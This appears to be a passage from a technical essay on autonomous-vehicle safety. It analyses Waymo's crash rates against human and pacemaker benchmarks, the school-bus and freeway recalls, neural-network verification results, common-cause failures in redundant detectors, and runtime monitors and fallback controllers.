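Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, appears to have the largest public field record for learned perception and planning. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Because Waymo often changes its software and keeps moving into new cities, its safety record combines evidence from many versions and many kinds of street. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, but neither seems to have published figures that allow the same comparison.

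### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The rates are rounded, but the actual counts can be calculated from the other figures. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. The human benchmark must therefore be 58 crashes, and Waymo's cars had three. The same calculation gives 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 expected.

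Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The benchmark for serious crashes varies widely by location, at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

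The any-injury benchmark also includes a correction for crashes not reported to police, which a federal study estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The other two benchmarks are uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

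Three crashes is a small number to base a rate on. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which finds the range of long-run averages that fit the observed count. A true average of 0.62 crashes over this distance would give a 2.5% chance of three or more, and a true average of 8.8 would give a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The interval for three crashes is therefore 0.62 to 8.8, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, and even its upper end is less than a sixth of the benchmark.

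Waymo's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their most recent study there, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, compared Waymo with human drivers by type of crash over 56.7 million miles. Nearly four-fifths of the current record is newer than the data in that study, so the method has been peer reviewed but most of the data has not.

The reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% after 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) to 94% after 220 million (Quartz). Both figures correspond to about three crashes, so the improvement seems to come from driving more miles without adding to the count.

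A crash enters that count only when Waymo has a police report that classes someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal. Until then, Waymo lists the crash's status as unknown. In June 2026 an SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. This crash is apparently not among the three, perhaps because the police report had not arrived. Adding it would raise the serious-crash rate by a third, even though the Waymo was stationary.

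### From miles to hours

Comparing the cars with pacemakers requires an average speed to convert miles into hours. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, including stops, 271.3 million miles take 18.1 million hours, or about 2,060 years of continuous driving. The last two columns show what each hourly rate means for someone who rides 300 hours a year (about 50 minutes a day) and for a patient whose pacemaker runs continuously.

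| Event | Rate per hour | Hours per year | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo crash with serious injury or death | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Waymo crash with any injury | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 1 in 330 |
| Human benchmark, serious injury or death | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Therapy-compromising pacemaker malfunction | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8,766 | 1 in 7,400 |

Serious Waymo crashes are about 11 times as common per hour as therapy-compromising malfunctions in the ACCOLADE DR pacemakers. They are less than half as common per year, because the patient has 29 times as many hours of exposure. If pacemakers had such malfunctions at Waymo's hourly crash rate, about one patient in 690 would experience one each year.

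The assumed speed matters much less. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's hourly rates would be two-thirds higher. More driving also explains why accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the company's crash rate per mile was falling, as the Los Angeles Times found in federal data.

The table compares different kinds of events. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it, and 88 of its 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, in many of which the other driver presumably hit the Waymo from behind. Boston Scientific counts a malfunction whether or not it hurt anyone, and a patient with a good natural heart rhythm may not notice one. Both rates would be lower if they excluded crashes Waymo didn't cause and pacemaker malfunctions that did no harm, but nobody has published the data needed to make either adjustment.

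The crash count also combines broken equipment with wrong decisions. The closest implant equivalent of a driving mistake is an inappropriate shock from an ICD, and the rates of these shocks ranged from 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Waymo's rate for crashes with any injury is slightly above that range. But the ICD rates include every inappropriate shock, while Waymo's rate includes a wrong decision only if it leads to a crash that hurts someone, so Waymo's total rate of wrong decisions must be higher than its crash rate suggests.

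### How far to trust the comparison

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, requires operators to report any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so the company can't simply leave out inconvenient crashes. Waymo also publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

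Insurance data provide a partial check that depends more on fault. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

The benchmark adjustments do not account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and crash rates are higher late at night. But an error in the benchmark would erase Waymo's advantage only if human drivers' true serious-crash rate were 19 times lower than the benchmark, enough to match Waymo's three crashes, or nearly 7 times lower if Waymo's true average were at the top of its confidence interval.

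Another objection is that a Waymo often drives empty between passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be injured in a crash. This probably explains some of the difference in injuries, but it can't explain all of it, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

The restriction to certain roads is a more serious obstacle to generalising. The figures come from surface streets that Waymo had mapped, in cities with little snow, so they are not evidence about freeways or icy roads. The chair of the National Academies committee pointed out that restricting the operating conditions is a legitimate way to make a system safe. The safety claim should then cover only those conditions.

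Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo says an independent audit found this arrangement consistent with industry best practice. The audit may well be right, but the crash rate still reflects the combined performance of the cars and the staff. The published figures therefore can't be used to determine how often the cars would crash without help.

Pooling software versions is hard to avoid because, as Waymo points out, dividing the miles between releases leaves less data for each. By the rule of three, showing that one release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash (3 / 0.21). Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week by March 2026, so a single release could pass that test in less than four weeks. Supporting the pacemaker rate would take 3 billion miles, assuming an average of 15 miles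 an hour, or about 14 years at Waymo's weekly mileage with the same software throughout.

Deaths are the outcome with the least data. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions by August 2026, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers rear-ended empty Waymos. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian and the impact threw him into the side of an empty Waymo.

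The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, predicts 2.96 deaths over Waymo's distance. Waymo's three fatal collisions are close to that number, but a count this small is compatible with a much better or worse record than average. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

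If we count only deaths that a Waymo caused, there were none in 271.3 million miles, which nearly meets the 275-million-mile test. But that test assumes that the system stayed the same throughout and drove the same mix of roads as the national figure covers.

### A software fault in 3,067 cars

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights stop flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. Waymo's filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the cause.

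The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing either part in its old setting would probably not have revealed the problem.

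This is a clear example of a systematic fault. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. Every Waymo with that software would presumably have made the same mistake in the same situation. In a bad batch of pacemakers, by contrast, most of the devices keep working for years.

Software faults can also be much quicker to find and correct. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. The whole process took about two months, whereas the INGENIO and ACCOLADE battery faults took years to emerge, and the correction did not require surgery, as replacing a pacemaker does.

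Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so none of these events appears in its injury statistics. However, its cars had committed at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin alone by January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Dividing 24 by the company's 21.1 million Austin miles through June gives 1.1 violations per million miles, more than twice its rate of injury crashes in the city, 0.52. The violation rate is a minimum because the mileage includes five months after the count.

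The new software did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The car had stopped correctly and drove on because of a person's wrong answer, so correcting the August fault could not have prevented this violation.

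Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars are safer around school buses than people are, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the Austin district. He may be right, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

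### Three cars in one closed road

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the recall covered more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

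On 5 November three Waymos entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

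Three cars in one closure suggest a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault makes several units fail. If the software misreads a particular arrangement of cones, the second and third cars will probably follow the first.

Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Its safety comparison excludes freeways, so it wouldn't have counted an injury there. A regulator relying on the 95% reduction in serious crashes would have had no reason to act. The DMV instead asked whether the cars could handle a specific situation. Before lifting the ban, it wants evidence that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

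### What "safer than a human driver" permits

Taken literally, this criterion would have allowed Waymo 57 serious crashes over the distance in which it had three. The human benchmark of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is more than 200 times the pacemaker rate. Waymo says that comparing its cars with the human benchmark measures their effect on road safety, and that it uses a separate process to decide whether to release each version of the software. It doesn't treat beating the benchmark as proof that its cars are safe enough.

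The argument for the criterion is that waiting leads to more deaths. Waymo cites RAND research which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than holding them back for years until they are much safer. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it depends on the cars replacing human driving, and it doesn't settle who should bear the remaining risk. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, thinks driverless cars should meet a higher standard than people, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

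The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A system that beat this average by 5% would pass the test, but many sober, attentive drivers would be at greater risk riding in it than driving themselves. This probably applies to few of Waymo's passengers, because its margin is much larger. To do better than Waymo on the any-injury measure, a driver would need a crash rate below 18% of the average, which is hard to achieve because even a perfect driver can be hit from behind.

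A crash in Santa Monica shows how much a safety comparison depends on which human driver is the benchmark. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from between stopped cars near her school. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

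If Waymo's model is right, the car reacted better than a good driver would have. But the comparison assumes the driver was also going 17 miles an hour, and a careful driver might have been going slower past a school at drop-off time. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 takes 15² = 225. With the same brakes and reaction time, a car going 15 when the child appeared at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation of the crash that covers the car's speed as well as its reaction, since it includes how the car was meant to behave in school zones.

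An average can also hide a group of people who are worse off. The benchmark predicts 93 pedestrian injury crashes over Waymo's distance, and Waymo had 7. If one of the 93 would have involved a wheelchair user, a detector fault that made such crashes five times as likely would lead to five of them. Even if all five were added to the seven, Waymo could still report 87% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, although its cars would have made the streets more dangerous for wheelchair users.

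The comparison is different for implants because the patient is already ill. If a slow heart rhythm gives someone a 10% chance of dying within a year (an invented figure), a pacemaker with a 1 in 7,400 chance of a therapy-compromising malfunction is clearly worth having. A pacemaker that fails ten times as often is also worth having if nothing better is available. The FDA takes this into account when it weighs benefit against risk. The patient also receives the benefit, bears most of the risk, and can refuse the operation.

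Unlike a passenger, a child crossing the road can't refuse the risk from a Waymo. The closest equivalent of the medical test would be whether each group exposed to the cars is safer than it would be with human drivers. Pedestrians as a whole appear to be much safer so far, but seven crashes are too few to show whether children or wheelchair users are safer too.

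## Proof, redundancy and fallback modes around a learned component

At its early-2026 mileage, Waymo would need about 14 years without a software change to support the pacemaker rate by counting failures. Engineers can also support a reliability claim by proving that a particular failure is impossible, adding a second component that should fail on different occasions, or building a simpler controller that takes over when the main one seems unfit. All of these methods depend on assumptions, some of which are hard to justify for a learned component.

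### Proving how long a pacemaker can wait

In 2007 Boston Scientific published the specification of an older pacemaker as a challenge for researchers in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check designs. McMaster University in Canada hosts the challenge. Entrants can submit complete software for a given chip or only a formal statement of the requirements, according to *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, a page from SQRL, the university's software quality laboratory. The University of Pennsylvania's *Pacemaker Challenge* lists three basic requirements: the heart must not beat too slowly, it must not beat too fast, and the lower chambers must contract at a set interval after the upper ones.

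Jiang, Pajic and colleagues proved in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* that a model of a dual-chamber pacemaker meets the slow limit. Suppose the physician sets a minimum of 60 beats a minute and a delay of 150 milliseconds between the upper and lower chambers. At most 1,000 milliseconds may then pass between lower-chamber beats. After each of these beats, the pacemaker waits up to 850 milliseconds for the upper chambers to beat, and paces them if they don't. It then waits up to 150 milliseconds for the lower chambers and paces those if necessary. The longest gap is therefore 850 + 150 = 1,000 milliseconds. If the upper chambers beat naturally after 600 milliseconds, the pacemaker paces the lower chambers at 750 milliseconds unless they have already beaten.

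This can be checked by hand, but the pacemaker that Jiang and colleagues modeled has five timers that run at once and reset one another. They described each timer as a timed automaton, a set of states with clocks and rules for moving between them, and used a program called UPPAAL to check every combination of states and timings that the system could reach. Their model heart could beat in either chamber at any moment. A real heart can't do anything that this model can't, so a limit that holds for the model holds for every patient. They repeated the check for all 8,000 combinations of settings.

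A result like this has no confidence level and doesn't depend on how often a given rhythm occurs, so no amount of failure-free operation could replace it. But it applies to the model, not to the battery or the lead. It also assumes that every signal the pacemaker registers is a heartbeat. If the device mistakes muscle noise for heartbeats, as some ACCOLADE pacemakers did in Safety Mode, the gap between registered beats stays under 1,000 milliseconds even though the patient's heart may not be beating.

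A pacemaker can also follow its specification and still cause harm. An early beat in the lower chambers can travel backwards to the upper chambers, where the pacemaker registers it as a natural beat. After the usual delay, the pacemaker paces the lower chambers. That pulse travels backwards too, and the cycle can repeat at up to the maximum programmed rate. Jiang and colleagues reproduced this loop by checking the pacemaker and the heart together. A test that feeds the pacemaker a fixed list of signals wouldn't reveal the loop, because the pacemaker's pulses don't affect the signals that follow.

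Boston Scientific's remedy is a rule that detects eight repetitions with a nearly constant interval and then briefly ignores the upper chambers. When Jiang and colleagues added a version of this rule to their model, the loop could no longer persist, and both rate limits still held. However, UPPAAL can't store earlier measurements, so they compared each interval with a fixed range instead of with previous intervals. Their proof therefore applies to a close approximation of the manufacturer's rule.

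Other entries had larger gaps. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a paper on designing pacemakers with machine learning, reviews a formal specification from 2009 that omitted the periods after each beat when a pacemaker must ignore signals. The specification's developers also never proved that it satisfied the original document.

### Checking a neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have built a version of it from 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

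In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated ten properties that the networks should have. One requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. Testers could try a million such encounters and still miss one that violates the property. A solver instead searches the whole range of encounters for a violation, and the property is proved if the solver can show that none exists.

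The search is possible because each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose a small network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The solver has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the limits gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove this. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. When x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs zero, and when x is negative, the first one does. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, so the property is proved.

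Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds tight enough to show that many neurons are always on or always off. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools now combine such bounds with splitting, which checks a neuron's on and off cases separately, and run on graphics processors. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and others never finished. In 2025, three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check.

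The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on some of the competition's benchmarks. A violation means the tool found an input that breaks the property.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
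| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Size is clearly not the only obstacle. The tool settled every check on VGGNet-16, which has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of those checks allowed only one pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the checks on vision transformers, which are tiny by current standards but contain more complicated mathematical operations. (The α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer benchmark and had removed the easiest cases and those where a standard attack succeeded, so the unsolved share would be lower on ordinary images.)

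A quarter of the ACAS Xu checks ended in a violation. These violations are still useful because they give engineers specific encounters to examine and perhaps correct. The traffic-sign results are more worrying for perception. The most accurate of the three networks classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but the tool couldn't prove a single robustness property for any of the three, and in 43 of 45 cases it found a change to the image that misled the network.

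The verification tools contain faults too. In one benchmark, all 50 cases contain a planted violation, yet one tool reported proofs that 12 of them had none, and another did so for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, although its own team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues also found violations that, because of rounding, appeared on one type of computer but not on another. They would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next competition for July 2026.

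### Why "detect every pedestrian" has no such proof

An ACAS Xu property is a statement about distances, angles and speeds, so anyone can write down the encounters it covers. A similar property for pedestrian detection would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, and no formula separates those images from the rest. A program that could separate them perfectly would already be the detector the engineers were trying to build. The National Academies make the same point about cars.

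Researchers therefore prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take one image with a known label and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The competition's transformer benchmark allows each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. Its object-detection benchmark uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels and requires a network to keep detecting the same object after such changes.

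Local robustness doesn't cover a pedestrian who turns round or steps into shadow, because that alters many pixels by much more than the small changes it covers. According to the National Academies, the existing methods also don't scale to large, deep networks. The VGGNet-16 result shows that they can for at least one property, but the National Academies' claim seems right for any property that would matter on a road.

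Another approach is to let a second neural network define the images. One competition benchmark uses a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. The solver checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one for every setting in a small range. α,β-CROWN proved 9 of these properties and found violations of the other 12. Such a property is much closer to a meaningful specification, but it covers only images the generator can produce, so a proof would not apply to a snow-covered vehicle if the generator never draws one.

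Dong and colleagues question whether such proofs are worth pursuing. They argue that practical uses always tolerate some risk, so an assessor needs to know what proportion of inputs the network gets wrong, not whether any bad input exists. This seems right for perception, where a violation might require a pattern of pixels that no camera will ever record. It is less convincing for ACAS Xu, which has so few input variables that ruling out every violation is realistic.

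A partial proof also saves testing only if the developer can find the encounters it doesn't cover and test them directly. Suppose a proof covers 90% of a car's encounters, and the developer wants to support an overall miss rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The other 10% can then have a miss rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and supporting that rate takes 20 million of those encounters without a miss. Random driving would have to produce 200 million encounters to include that many, the same number as without the proof.

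### When two channels fail together

If one detector misses a pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, adding another just as good might seem to reduce the rate to one in 100 million. Engineers correct for common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of one channel's failures that also defeat the other:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the failure probability of each channel. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.1, the result is 10⁻⁵ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁵.

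| β | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 910 times |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |

The shared term dominates unless β is about as small as p. A third channel would barely help if the same causes made all three fail.

The best-known evidence that independently written programs fail on the same inputs is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed.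 But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs.

The students had often made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Two neural networks seem likely to have more in common than two students' programs, because developers often train them on the same images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image classifiers with quite different architectures tended to get the same images wrong, while their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Both results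 make it hard to assume that β is very small for pedestrian detectors, although neither study measured it.

Different types of sensor should have fewer failures in common. A camera needs light, whereas radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply their own signal and work in the dark. But a van can hide a child from all three, and dense fog affects both cameras and lidar. Bad conditions can produce common-cause failures even if the sensors have no fault in common. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and one in 10 in dense fog, that 1% of encounters are in fog, and that their misses are independent within each kind of weather. Then:

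- each sensor misses about 2 in 1,000 pedestrians overall
- multiplying the two averages gives 4 × 10⁻⁶
- the true probability that both miss is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

The real figure is about 25 times the naive one, and β is roughly 5%. Shared training labels can make joint failures more common. If an annotator overlooks a crouching person in the camera image and developers copy the labels to the lidar data, both networks learn the same mistake.

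*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* recommends at least three redundant networks that differ in their inputs, or in their type of model, training data and development team. It notes that ISO 26262 counts three or more simultaneous independent faults as a "safe fault" that needs no further protection, and suggests that three networks failing together might qualify. That holds only if the networks fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not find such independence even in ordinary programs. The FAA's single-failure rule is sounder because it leaves it to the applicant to show that failures are independent.

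Measuring β also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 0.01, developers need about 300 misses by one detector, none of them shared by the other. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, that takes 3 million encounters. By the rule of three, 3 million encounters without a joint failure would also show directly that the pair fails together less than once in a million. So splitting the claim into p and β saves no testing, unless the developers have another reason to believe the failures are separate.

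### Handing over to a simpler controller

A backup doesn't have to be as capable as the component it protects. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, described an arrangement, often called the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller stands by for a complex one. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777 airliner, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. In a driverless car, the arrangement could work as follows:

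1. A trained planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. A monitor works out where the car will be by the next check, a tenth of a second later.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the car to safety from there, the car follows the planner's path.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the path and the simple controller brakes within the lane.
5. The simple controller keeps control until the car has stopped or a fixed set of conditions allows the planner to resume.

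The planner can then be wrong in any way without causing a collision, as long as the monitor and the simple controller work. Engineers can prove far more about these two components than about the planner. Even a small neural network could serve as the simple controller. In the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 stability checks on a 275-parameter system that controlled a simulated quadrotor drone, and found violations of the other 12.

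The monitor must react while the simple controller can still prevent the collision, since a warning half a second before impact comes too late. It must also be independent of the planner. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* would let developers treat the network as a component with no safety role, but only if the monitor meets the full safety integrity level that the network would otherwise have needed. Developers must also look for shared causes of failure and for ways a fault in the network or the monitor could spread to the other. If both run on the same overheating computer, the monitor may stop just when the planner fails.

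In the harm-rate equation, c is the probability that something else catches a failure. For this architecture, c is the probability that the monitor reacts in time, multiplied by the probability that the simple controller then succeeds. If both are 99%, c is about 98%, and about one dangerous failure in 50 gets through.

### What a false alarm costs

A monitor that checks the planner ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 is a false alarm, and false alarms are independent, the car brakes for no reason about once every three hours. Passengers would soon object, and some of the stops would cause harm. The harm-rate equation therefore needs another term:

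λ_harm = d × m × (1 − c) × h + f × g

Here f is the number of false alarms per hour and g is the probability that one causes harm, for example because the car behind hits the stopped car. If g is one in 100,000, the false alarms alone cause 0.36 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour, 240 times the pacemaker rate. To stay within that rate, the car could have no more than one false alarm in about 670 hours, even if nothing else went wrong.

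Doctors face the same compromise when they program an ICD, but engineers can make a car's false alarms less disruptive by not treating every alarm as an emergency. The National Academies describe a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down and approach until it gets a better view, or turn up its headlights at night. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, so engineers can make the monitor more sensitive.

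### A car has no universally safe stop

A lift can safely stop wherever it is, but a car that stops on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than before. Braking within the lane, pulling over and driving on to the next exit are each right only in some situations. To choose between them, the car must perceive its surroundings, which it may no longer be able to do.

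A fallback can fail if it depends on the same kind of judgement whose errors it is meant to protect against, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. It pulled over because it had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, according to the report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise (2024).

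During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped where they were. One stopped car is mostly a nuisance, but many cars stopping at once for the same reason could hold up an ambulance. Engineers therefore have to assess a fallback mode both for one vehicle and for the whole fleet using it at the same time.

### Why a planner is easier to monitor than perception

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a rule for safe following distances in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The minimum gap to the car in front is

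d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the following car, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The rule assumes that the following car might accelerate at a during the reaction time and then brake at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. With both cars at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

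d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

A monitor can calculate this distance in a tiny fraction of a second and reject any path that leaves a smaller gap. The check doesn't depend on why the planner chose the path or whether a better one exists. Engineers can prove that, while the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance and brakes when the gap becomes too small will not hit the car in front. The assumptions still need care, because if a wet road limits the following car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the required gap rises to 59 metres.

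But the monitor gets the gap and the speeds from the perception system. If the detector misses a stationary lorry, the monitor has no distance to check, and it approves a path that ends in a collision. Checking perception requires information from another source about what is on the road.

That second view can be simpler than the first. A pedestrian detector has to classify objects, but a monitor may only need to detect whether something solid is in the way. Lidar can do this without a neural network, by counting the points returned from the space the car is about to enter. If more than a few are above the road surface, the car brakes. Such a monitor would react to a crouching person, a fallen tree or an overturned lorry, even if no training set had included one. It would also react to steam, spray and drifting plastic bags, and it could not ignore them without classifying what it detects.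 It might also miss a person lying flat.

Developers can instead try to detect situations the network can't handle reliably. The National Academies recommend that each learned component have its own novelty detector, and that the car have another to detect when it leaves its permitted operating conditions. A system designed for freeways in daylight and good weather might use satellite positioning to confirm that the car is on a freeway and a camera to check for fog. A neural network used for these checks will also make errors.

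Novelty detectors have a more basic limitation, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If all the vehicles in the training data are rigid, the network does not need to represent bending. The novelty detector may then fail to distinguish an articulated vehicle that folds in the middle from an ordinary bus.

### How well existing safeguards work

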